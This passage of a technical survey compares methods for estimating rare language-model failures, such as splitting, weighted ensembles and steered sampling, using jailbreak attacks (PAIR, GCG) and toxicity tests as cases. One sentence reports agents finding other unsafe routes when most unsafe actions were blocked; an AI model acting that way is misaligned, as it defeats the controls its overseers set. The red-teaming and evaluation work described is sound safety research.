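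The gain shrinks quickly for anything more complicated than one token. Words in any order are harder than words in a fixed order because the proposal has to cover every ordering. Training also takes the same amount of compute however common the event is, so the method is less efficient than ordinary sampling for common events. For the three-word sequences, it became more efficient once the probability fell to around 1 in 30,000.

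A test with a profanity classifier comes closer to a safety failure. At the strictest threshold, the event had a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and the trained proposal needed 64 samples where ordinary sampling needed 34,858. But by the published timings, training the proposal takes 213 seconds, longer than the roughly 160 seconds it takes to draw the ordinary samples. A tester would also have to train the proposal again for each new prompt or kind of failure.

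The longest texts had 50 tokens, and the larger model tested, Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, generated only 10 tokens. Answers of several hundred tokens, where unequal weights harm the estimate most, remain untested, as do surrogates for failures that can't be reduced to particular words.

### Reusing the model's own text

The other methods in this group let the original model write all the text and steer only which pieces to keep. In February 2026 Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It starts with a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps the new version or returns to the old one, with odds that favour a chosen score. Over many steps, the texts follow the distribution

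$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)},$$

where $\phi$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the bias. In the weight $p(y)/p_\lambda(y)$ the token probabilities cancel, which leaves $Z e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$. A tester therefore needs neither the model's weights nor its token probabilities, only the ability to have it continue a partial text. The constant $Z$ is unknown, but combining runs with different values of $\lambda$ gives an estimate of it.

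Dorman and colleagues estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. For the same number of generated tokens, their method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Some of the least readable texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them a high probability. Doubling the length of the runs sometimes substantially changed the estimates for the rarest texts, so those estimates are best treated as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

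Yang and colleagues tried Dorman's method on five of their single-token events, with the same surrogate as the score and 1.38 times as much compute as their own estimate used. Both methods did about equally well on events of around 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 90,000. On the three rarer events, Dorman's method never produced the token, while Iterative Unalignment came within about 36% of the true value each time. Yang and colleagues ran Dorman's method with fixed settings and made one estimate per event, so tuning might have narrowed the gap, although rewriting endings at random is a slow way to reach a token that almost never appears.

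Weighted Ensemble sampling also comes from molecular simulation. Liu, Didier and colleagues introduced it for text in October 2026 in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model writes many answers in parallel, and at set points the program sorts the partial answers into groups. It copies members of small groups and drops members of large ones until all groups are about the same size, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

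Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look bland and two look likely to fail, so the two groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Dropping bland answers and copying the other two leaves 50 in each group without changing either group's total weight. Each answer in the second group then has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of those 50 fail and none of the bland ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The model itself writes every token, so there are no token ratios to accumulate.

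Liu and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average for any grouping, though a poor grouping makes it noisy. They grouped by the model's internal activations early in an answer, and later by the judge's score for the text so far. In a test with toxic stories, where the probability of failure was about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping only by the judge's score was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

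On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble sampling came closer to the reference values than steered proposals did. But the steered model seems to have worked badly in this comparison, since it gave harmful answers less often than the unsteered model on two of the three requests reported in detail. Those two requests drew harmful answers 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. At those rates, ordinary sampling with the same number of answers (1,024) would have been about as precise as Weighted Ensemble. On the third request, where the rate was 0.25%, Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied less than half as much as ordinary sampling's would have, though this is based on only five runs.

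The versions that used activations have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common, and reused the old samples. The estimates that used activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. Those from steered proposals were 58% too low, because steering had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

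### What each method requires

All of these methods need a judge or some other test for failure. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Access to the target model | Information needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton's estimators | Gradients and logits | The exact distribution of prompts and a target token |
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and token probabilities | Example texts, and failures with which to choose the settings |
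| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and token probabilities | A surrogate that responds before the first failure |
| Dorman and colleagues' method | Continuations of partial texts | A score that changes gradually |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Continuations, and preferably activations | A signal that separates promising partial answers from the rest |

Outsiders who test a commercial model usually can't see its weights or activations. That leaves them with Dorman's method and the version of Weighted Ensemble that groups by score alone, if the model's interface lets them continue a partial answer. Both methods depend entirely on how well the score tracks progress toward a failure. For the toxic stories, a judge's score tracked progress so poorly that ordinary sampling did better.

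## Multilevel splitting with a learned measure of closeness to failure

Weighted Ensemble sampling copies the partial answers that look likely to fail and drops some of the others. Structural engineers use a related method, called subset simulation or multilevel splitting, to estimate how often buildings and bridges would fail in earthquakes. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, but it needs a number for how close each test came to failure. In 2026, two groups tried to get such a number for language models from the models' activations.

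### Five steps of one in ten

Suppose a tower fails if its roof moves more than a metre. Let $x$ be the simulated ground motion and $g(x)$ the roof's movement, which serves as the closeness function. Any run that passes one metre has also passed 80 centimetres and 50 centimetres, so these events are nested. If $F_1$ is the most common of them and $F_m$ is the failure, then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

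Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains how Siu-Kui Au and James Beck turned this identity into an algorithm. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called importance splitting. The algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a set of inputs from their ordinary distribution and compute $g$ for each.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the inputs exceed.
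3. Keep that tenth and make small random changes to them, rejecting any change that falls below the threshold, until the set is full again. A further acceptance rule keeps likely inputs likely, so the new set follows the original distribution restricted to the region above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure level, then count the share of inputs that fail.

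A failure probability of one in 100,000 is $0.1^5$, so splitting can reach it through five levels, each with a probability of one in ten. Direct sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. With splitting, if each level has $N$ independent inputs, the estimate of each one-in-ten probability has a squared relative error of $9/N$. These add up to $45/N$ over the five levels, so a 10% error takes 4,500 inputs per level, or 22,500 in total. Real runs need more because inputs made by small changes resemble each other and so aren't independent. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows 20,000 per level for this case, or 100,000 in total, which is still a hundredth of the number direct sampling needs.

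Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in 10 billion, the number of runs splitting needs in the ideal case rises fourfold, to 90,000, while direct sampling needs a trillion.

These savings disappear if $g$ only records pass or fail, because all the early inputs then tie at zero and there is no top tenth to keep. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal closeness function for text would be the probability that a partial answer ends in failure. Before the first token, this is the failure probability to be estimated, so computing the function includes solving the original problem. Learning it from ordinary runs is no easier, because if one run in 100,000 fails, 100,000 runs supply only about one example of failure.

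### How SCARCE learns closeness

In SCARCE, released in June 2026, Wang and colleagues avoid this shortage by learning from failures caused by deliberate attacks. Their method has four parts.

An encoder turns each answer into a point in space. For jailbreaks, the encoder is Llama Guard 3, which also serves as the judge. Averaging its last-layer activations on the target model's answer gives 4,096 numbers, which a small network compresses to 64. The method depends on failures and normal cases lying in different regions of this space.

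A closeness function, which Wang and colleagues call a ruler, then gives each point a single score. One version draws a line from the average normal case to the average failure and measures how far along it a point lies. Another measures a point's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most.

The thresholds work as in ordinary subset simulation, with about a tenth of the points passing each level.

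Finally, a correction accounts for the mismatch between a high score and a real failure. Let $A$ be the region above a chosen score and $T$ the true failures. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(T)=P(A)\,\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}.$$

The fraction's numerator is precision, the share of the region that is real failures, and its denominator is recall, the share of real failures that lie in the region. Wang and colleagues measure both on labelled data. Suppose splitting estimates $P(A)$ as 0.00002, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 25%. The corrected estimate is 0.00002 × 0.9 / 0.25 = 0.000072.

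A recall that low is realistic because the threshold that worked best, the 75th percentile of the known failures' scores, leaves three quarters of those failures outside the region. The estimate accounts for them only through the correction.

### A population with few attackers

To create a setting where jailbreaks are rare, Wang and colleagues imagine a population in which a share $\eta$ of users are attackers. They assume other users cause negligibly few failures, so the overall failure probability is $\eta$ times the attackers' success rate.

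The attackers use PAIR, in which an attacker model revises a jailbreak over several turns. Their success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was between 5% and 25%, depending on the turn. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000.

Under this model, the failure is rare only because the attack success rate is multiplied by $\eta$. A tester could measure a 5% success rate to within 10% using about 1,900 attacks, then multiply by 0.001. Wang and colleagues compute their reference values this way, so the experiment tests whether splitting can recover a number that is easy to get without it. It doesn't test the harder case of a failure that stays rare even under attack, or one that ordinary users trigger by accident. Wang and colleagues leave a realistic model of user behaviour to future work.

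### The image check

The first test of the method used a classifier of handwritten digits, where a failure is a random disturbance to the image that changes the classifier's answer. Testing a million disturbances for each of 100 images gave an average failure rate of 0.40%. The five best closeness functions gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%. Traditional subset simulation, with settings from an earlier study, gave 0.96%, and its average error per image was roughly 400 to 500 times as large as theirs.

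This is good evidence that a learned closeness function can give accurate estimates when the space is orderly, but weak evidence that it reduces the number of runs needed. SCARCE used between 661,000 and 715,000 classifier runs per image, not far below the million used for the reference. At a failure rate of 0.4%, direct sampling would reach a 10% error with about 25,000 runs.

### The jailbreak results

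For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues collected 40,320 records covering 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with 20 turns of attack on each. An answer counted as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe.

The best closeness function, the first principal component, had a mean relative error of 2.6% against the reference values, over five turns and values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The reference values were uncertain by 27.9% on average in either direction, so the error relative to the true values could be larger than 2.6%. The close agreement is also less surprising because the correction and the reference values seem to come from the same collection of attacks. If those attacks were unrepresentative, the estimates and the reference values would both be wrong.

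Results depended heavily on the choice of closeness function:

| Closeness function | Mean relative error | Divergence between normal and failing scores |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 2.6% | 2.91 |
| Line between the two averages | 2.8% | 2.82 |
| Fisher discriminant | 17% | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the failures | 57% | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1.13 |
| Line between the averages, rotated by 90° | 3,996% | 0.04 |

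The rotated line was the most accurate choice on the digits but the worst here. Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the failures vary along it, also did well on the digits. But in Llama Guard's space, 56 of the 64 dimensions had almost no variation, so the scaling magnified noise. Raising the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 did not remove this error.

A tester therefore needs a way to choose a closeness function without knowing the answer. Wang and colleagues propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the scores of normal cases to those of failures, taken at the attack turn where it is smallest. This is sound because at $\eta=0.001$ there are 999 ordinary users for every attacker. If an ordinary conversation is even a thousandth as likely as an attack to score high, ordinary conversations make up about half of the high-scoring region and the estimate roughly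 doubles. A measure that treats both kinds of error alike can fail to reflect this. Logistic regression, for example, separated the labelled cases best by one common measure, yet its estimates were off by more than 100%.

The evidence for the rule is weak, though, and Wang and colleagues call the result preliminary. The rule's ranking of only six closeness functions had a correlation of 0.83 with their ranking by accuracy, and the bootstrap interval for that correlation ran from 0 to 1. They also compared 14 candidate measures, so the best one's lead may be partly due to chance.

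### A second style of attack

Wang and colleagues next applied the same closeness function and threshold to GCG-style token-string attacks. With the old correction, the estimate was 42% too low. After they remeasured precision and recall on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.9%. When $\eta$ was 0.0001, the corrected estimate was 45% too high with 20,000 samples per level, and 7% too high with 200,000 samples per level and more rounds.

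So the direction that separates jailbreaks from harmless answers carried over to the new attack, but the correction did not. Measuring the correction again requires labelled examples of the new attack. If those examples are a fair sample, the tester can count how many succeeded, which is what the method was supposed to estimate.

### What the bound guarantees

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that limits overestimates. Let $P_l$ be the true probability of reaching level $l$ with the thresholds the run chose, and $\hat P_l$ the estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

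$$\hat P_l\le \frac{P_l}{\delta}\quad\text{at every level } l.$$

The proof uses the ratio $\hat P_l/P_l$, which starts at 1. If the ratio does not rise on average from one level to the next, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, by Ville's inequality. The guarantee therefore holds even if the tester stops early after looking at the results.

At 95% confidence, the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability. An estimate of one in 100,000 then implies a true probability of at least one in 2 million, though the true probability could be far higher than the estimate. Wang and colleagues at one point describe the estimate as a valid upper bound, but the result gives only a lower bound on the true probability. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough would need a limit on how far the estimate could fall below the true probability, which this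 result doesn't provide.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimated share at each level does not exceed the true share on average, and that the random changes have properly explored the region above each threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive thresholds can cause a small bias in either direction. With the correction included, the guarantee also assumes that the measured precision and recall are exact.

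### Estimating from activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) returned to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random prompts make one rare token the model's top choice. A natural measure of closeness to this event is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The failure occurs when this margin reaches zero.

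The earlier work already included a method that uses activations instead of searching for prompts. In Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton run the model on random prompts and record its activations just before it computes its logits. They split each activation into a part along one direction that favours the target token and a remainder. They then combine every part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many would produce the target token.

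The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but QLD requires them to be independent, a stronger condition. If a strong push toward the target token always comes with a remainder that favours some other token even more, the real model never produces the target. QLD would still pair that push with milder remainders and count the results as failures. In practice, QLD tends to overestimate the probability of failure, especially for the rarest tokens.

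Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies splitting to the same activations. It starts with 2,000 of them and keeps the 40% with the largest margins at each level, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. Between levels, the method moves each activation 900 small random steps. It uses a smooth distribution fitted to real activations to guide these steps toward typical values, and it rejects any step that takes the margin below the threshold.

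The experiments reused the small models and the range of rare probabilities from the earlier work. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling estimators often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no prompt that made the model output the token. GA-AMLS largely avoided this problem and had less overall bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

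Its worst errors were underestimates by a factor of 1,000 or more, mainly for prompts made of hexadecimal characters. These errors seem to come from the fitted distribution. In a test with 12 tokens, they affected 8% of tokens with the standard distribution and 92% with a normal distribution, which gives extreme activations much less probability.

### Why the ranking depends on the cost of underestimates

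Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-\log\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1,$$

where $\mu$ is the true probability and $\hat\mu$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not know. After that adjustment, importance sampling beat QLD.

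Parulekar and Liu instead use the loss

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, it penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, and at $\alpha=2$ with $\varepsilon=0$ it becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. A separate weight makes events of different rarity count about equally. For every $\alpha$, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss.

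Without the fitted curves, both activation methods beat importance sampling, but their own order depends on $\alpha$. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

| Model | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

A few large underestimates account for the reversal. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the penalty at $\alpha=1.5$ is about 59 for an estimate 1,000 times too low, the same as for one 1,000 times too high. At $\alpha=2$, the penalty is 992 for the low estimate and 5.9 for the high one. Someone who fears missing a catastrophic failure would therefore prefer QLD, while someone who must divide limited effort among many possible failures might prefer GA-AMLS.

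The true values are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, giving its estimated probability a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha=1.5$, and its advantage was mostly in the rarer events.

### Internal states and unknown failures

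A prompt of fixed length has finitely many possible wordings, so it can produce only a finite set of activations. The random steps in GA-AMLS move through the continuous space between them. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations their method finds may not correspond to any sequence of tokens. Their estimate is therefore the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, and it may count failures from activations that no user could cause. QLD's artificial combinations may also not correspond to any sequence of tokens.

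SCARCE may have it too. The reported running times for its jailbreak estimates are a few hundred milliseconds, too short for the target model to write thousands of new answers, so the search apparently moved among points in Llama Guard's space. In contrast, every sample in Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method is text that the target model wrote.

Wu and Hilton accept this drawback because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, we can estimate the probability of one particular hash by treating the output as random. A method that has to find a failing prompt would return zero. An activation method avoids this problem, but it produces no failing prompt for a developer to read, so a wrong estimate is hard to detect.

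Failures unlike the training examples are a more serious problem for SCARCE. Suppose jailbreaks of a known kind have a probability of one in 10,000, and a second, equally common kind gets the same scores as harmless answers. The first threshold removes nearly all of the second kind. The correction doesn't restore them, because it measures recall only on known failures. The estimate would be about half the true value, and nothing in the output would show the error. The GCG test does not rule this out, since it used another kind of jailbreak and the same judge. A failure that Llama Guard mistakes for a safe answer would also be missing from the labels.

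Weighted Ensemble is less prone to this error because its estimate is right on average for any grouping. A single run may still easily miss a failure that the closeness measure does not capture.

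## Why language model failures lack a robustness measure

Engineers who test a car can measure how close it came to failing with little extra work. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car with an automatic transmission as its running example. The tester chooses the throttle and brake settings over 50 seconds, and the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. A run that peaks at 119.58 has a robustness of 0.42, while one that peaks at 120.21 breaks the limit and has a robustness of −0.21.

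This number has four useful properties:

- Its sign agrees with the specification. It is negative exactly when the car breaks the limit.
- Its size is a margin for nearby runs. If another run's speed differs from the first run's by less than 0.42 at every moment, that run also keeps to the limit.
- Fixed rules combine it with other requirements. If the engine speed has a limit too, the robustness of both limits together is the smaller of the two values, and its sign is still right.
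- It is informative before any failure. Runs that peak at 80 and 110 both pass, but their values of 40 and 10 show which came closer.

Testers of language models have used several substitutes:

| Score | Sign agrees with the specification | Margin for nearby runs | Rules for combining | Useful before a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Judge's score | Only as far as the judge and the cut-off are right | No | No | Sometimes, but not among refusals |
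| Inconsistency of repeated decisions | No | No | No | Yes, for inconsistency but not for crashes |
| Log-probability of a chosen target text | No | No | No | Yes |
| Propensity bound | No | No | No | Yes, with a good proposal |
| Surrogate signal | No, and it doesn't need to | No | No | Yes, by design |
| Learned closeness | Approximately | No | No | Yes, for failures like the labelled ones |

### Where failure begins

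A program can check whether a speed exceeds 120, but nobody has a formula for toxicity. Corbo and colleagues write that ethical and social norms are too imprecise for a standard algorithm to detect toxic text, so EvoTox relies on a trained classifier. The classifier's score has no natural boundary between pass and fail, so the tester has to choose one. Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, counts a conversation as showing a behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10. Subtracting the score from the cut-off gives a signed number, but lowering the cut-off to 6 could turn passes into failures without any change in the model.

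The judge's instructions also affect the sign. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats rubrics, the written criteria that a judge follows, as specifications whose wording and format can change the scores. Yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are more expressive but hard to turn into a number.

Other scores measure something related to failure. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to find both inconsistent driving decisions and consistent ones that lead to a critical failure. Entropy and action diversity detect only the inconsistent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues also mention the frequency of failures as a possible score, which would measure failure directly but stay at zero until the first crash.

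The log-probability of a target text has no threshold at which failure begins. A harmful text with a probability of one in a billion will still appear sometimes if the model answers enough queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore treat such probabilities as risks that add up across queries. They estimate each query's chance of producing a chosen behaviour, then use the largest estimates to forecast the risk over far more queries than they tested.

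The propensity bound mixes how often a failure occurs with how severe it is. A severe failure that scores 1 and occurs in one answer in 100 gives an expected score of 0.01. So does a mild failure that scores 0.1 and occurs in one answer in 10. If the specification forbids only the severe failure, only the first case violates it, even though both have the same expected score.

### Nearby answers and early progress

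A robustness margin requires a way to measure the distance between two runs. For the car, this distance is the largest difference in speed at any moment. For text, a tester could count changed words, but that count doesn't reflect changes in safety. Removing "never" from a warning never to mix two cleaning products makes it dangerous, while a complete paraphrase can be just as safe as the original. A low harm score for one answer therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer differing by one word is also safe.

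A true margin exists for the simple failure that Parulekar and Liu studied, in which a rare token becomes the model's top choice. If the token's logit is 3 below the highest one, the token can't become the top choice unless some logit changes by at least 1.5. But this margin is measured in logits, so it doesn't show how much a user could change the prompt without causing the failure. Also, few harmful behaviours depend on a single token.

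In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues require only that the share of real failures among high-scoring answers rises with the threshold, which is a weaker condition than a margin. This suits splitting, which works with whole populations of answers, but it guarantees nothing about the answers close to any particular one. Similarly, the correction for precision and recall adjusts the overall probability but leaves each misplaced answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

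Several substitutes do better at showing progress before a failure. The propensity bound, for example, can rise before the target model has failed at all, and a search can use such a number even if it has none of the other three properties.

### Why two scores of 0.4 don't combine

Suppose a model must avoid both toxic language and leaks of private data. Two judges score these from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure. People then check a large sample of answers and find that a toxicity score of 0.4 means a 2% chance of a real failure, while a privacy score of 0.4 means a 30% chance. With these invented figures, three answers might look like this:

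| Answer | Toxicity score | Privacy score | Smaller margin | Chance of a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about 2% |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | about 30% |
| R | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 3% |

The rule for "and" takes the smaller margin, so P and Q count as equally close to failure. A search that minimizes this margin would rank R ahead of Q, although Q is ten times as likely to be a real failure.

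Physical quantities can also have mismatched scales, like the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft. ForeSee, a tool in the yearly falsification competition, handles this by using numbers for some parts of a formula and only pass or fail for others. Even when mismatched scales misdirect the search, the smaller value is negative exactly when the run breaks one of the limits. But when the values come from two imperfect judges, the sign can be wrong too.

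Corbo and colleagues considered both the average and the maximum of their classifier's six category scores, but neither reliably measures how serious a failure is. An answer that scores 0.9 for threats and 0 for everything else has an average of 0.15. An answer that scores 0.2 in all six categories has a higher average, although most people would probably consider the threat worse. Using the maximum ranks the threat higher, but a score of 0.4 for profanity still counts as much as 0.4 for threats.

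A tester could use labelled examples to convert each score into a probability of failure. That would put the judges on a common scale, but probabilities don't follow the minimum and maximum rules either. If an answer has a 2% chance of being toxic and a 30% chance of leaking data, the chance of at least one failure is between 30% and 32%, depending on how often the two occur together.

The difference can be much larger over a long conversation. Suppose each of 100 turns has a 1% chance of a failure. The rule for "always" uses only the worst turn, which gives 1%. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To combine the probabilities correctly, a tester needs to know how the failures are related, and the separate scores don't contain that information.

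### The ideal score contains the original problem

The ideal closeness function that Yang and colleagues describe is the probability of eventual failure given the tokens so far:

$$g(y_{1:\ell})=P(\text{failure}\mid y_{1:\ell}).$$

Suppose a model starts its answer with a refusal 99% of the time, after which the chance of a failure is one in a million. The other 1% of the time it starts to comply, and the chance is then one in 100. Before the first token, the score is

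$$0.99\times0.000001+0.01\times0.01\approx0.0001.$$

After the opening, the score either falls to 0.000001 or rises to 0.01, so a search could immediately use it to choose which opening to pursue. At the end of the answer, the score is exactly 0 or 1, matching the specification.

The difficulty is in computing it. In general, the score is an average over every possible next token,

$$g(y_{1:\ell})=\sum_u p(u\mid y_{1:\ell})\,g(y_{1:\ell}u),$$

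and each term on the right is another average of the same kind. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible continuations of just ten tokens. A tester who could compute this average from the first token would already have the failure probability that the score was supposed to help find.

A tester can estimate a partial answer's chance of failure by sampling continuations instead of summing over all of them, but this works worst when failures are rare, which is when guidance would help the search most. If the chance is 10%, 100 samples estimate it to within about three percentage points. Distinguishing a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of samples for each partial answer.

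Even this ideal score would lack two properties of robustness. A value of 0.001 doesn't guarantee that a slightly different text is safe, and the ideal scores for two kinds of failure don't determine the chance that at least one occurs. Robustness is easier to compute because it measures the margin in a finished run instead. It helps the search only because a smaller margin often means a small change to the disturbances could cause a failure.

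### Learning from labelled failures

One response is to train a model to predict the score. Yang and colleagues point out that such a model may be used both to define the failure and to guide a search. To define the failure, it has to separate failing texts from harmless ones everywhere that matters. To guide a search, it also has to give sensible intermediate values to unfinished texts and to texts that don't fail. Ordinary samples contain too few failures to train it for either use.

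Wang and colleagues instead obtain the failures from deliberate attacks. They argue that traditional subset simulation requires more prior knowledge, because an expert must understand the failures well enough to design a closeness function by hand. Neural networks have made such functions faster to evaluate, but someone still has to choose what to measure. A safety classifier's activations already separate many harmful answers from harmless ones, so labelled examples may be enough to find a useful direction in those activations.

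This is a good argument when the failures of interest resemble known attacks. But Wang and colleagues also say that the geometry of these activations varies with the style of attack and the conversation turn. A tester therefore needs new labels whenever the attacks change.

### Separating the failure from the search signal

Iterative Unalignment needs no labelled failures, because a yes-or-no test defines the failure and the surrogate only guides the search. For example, a test can check whether an agent deleted important data, even though there is no natural measure of how close it came to doing so. Failures can therefore be defined by the actual risk rather than by what is easy to score.

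The guiding signal needs only three properties. It has to vary among texts that don't fail, raising it should tend to make the failure more likely, and it should be high for every important way of failing.

For example, a surrogate that rewards any delete command would cover every case in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. If one run in 10,000 contains such a command, and one in 100 of those also has the permissions, the failure occurs in one run in a million. A proposal that produces the command in half its runs, without changing how often the permissions accompany it, would produce the failure about once in 200 runs. Preliminary experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that their method can tolerate a signal broader than the failure, but that its errors grow with the mismatch.

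Adaptive stress testing (AST) already separates the failure verdict from the score that guides the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, each test returns both a yes-or-no event and a miss distance. A badly chosen miss distance can slow or misdirect the search, but it can't turn a harmless run into a failure. AST's score therefore has to meet fewer requirements than a score whose sign decides the verdict.

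If failures are common, the search may not need a measure of closeness to failure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) marks each of a model's answers as a pass or a fail by comparing it with a verified correct answer. Its tree search favours questions whose variations have often produced failures, while still trying less explored ones. Past failures therefore guide the search, but it lacks this guidance until it has found some.

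This separation seems the soundest response to the missing robustness measure for failures that only a person or a judge can recognise, because an error in the guide doesn't change what counts as a failure. The tester still has to find a guide that covers every important way of failing.

### Testing what can be formalized

Another response is to test only requirements that a program can check. This is more practical for agents than for chatbots, because agents act through tools and leave a log of what they did. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a formula in temporal logic. One such property requires authentication before any access to data.

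A formal rule gives the sign, but it doesn't always give a useful number. Suppose the margin is the smallest number of actions whose addition to or removal from the log would change the verdict. If an agent may send at most five emails, a log with two emails has a margin of 4, because the sixth email breaks the rule. A log with five has a margin of 1. A search could use this margin because it shrinks as the agent approaches the limit.

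Every log that satisfies the authentication rule has a margin of exactly 1, because adding one data access at the start always breaks the rule. This margin is correct but gives the search no direction. Limits on counts, times and amounts of money therefore suit falsification better than rules about order.

Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *ω-Regular Robustness*, try to derive a finer ranking from such rules without asking the user for numbers. They require acceptable sequences to rank above unacceptable ones, with zero as the boundary. A sequence should also rank higher if more changes are needed to make it break the rule, or if the system responds to requests faster. Ideally, negating the rule should reverse the ranking. Their ranking applies to infinite sequences that end in a repeating loop, such as a run in which a controller answers every request after two steps. An agent's log is finite,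 so a tester would have to adapt the method.

Writing the rule is often the hardest part. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the formula is wrong, a search can find a valid violation of a requirement that nobody intended. Rules about single actions can also miss the larger goal. In one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so these figures may change considerably.

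Some formal tests do not use a margin. Beaver takes any pass-or-fail check a programmer can write for a text, such as whether an answer contains an email address from a leaked collection. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the model passes, rather than sampling answers.

True robustness is available when a model produces a series of numbers. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, divide an answer into sentences or reasoning steps and average the token probabilities in each. The result is a record of the model's confidence over time, to which they apply signal temporal logic. They then convert the robustness $\rho$ into an estimated probability that the answer is correct, using

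$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\rho+\beta)}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned from examples.

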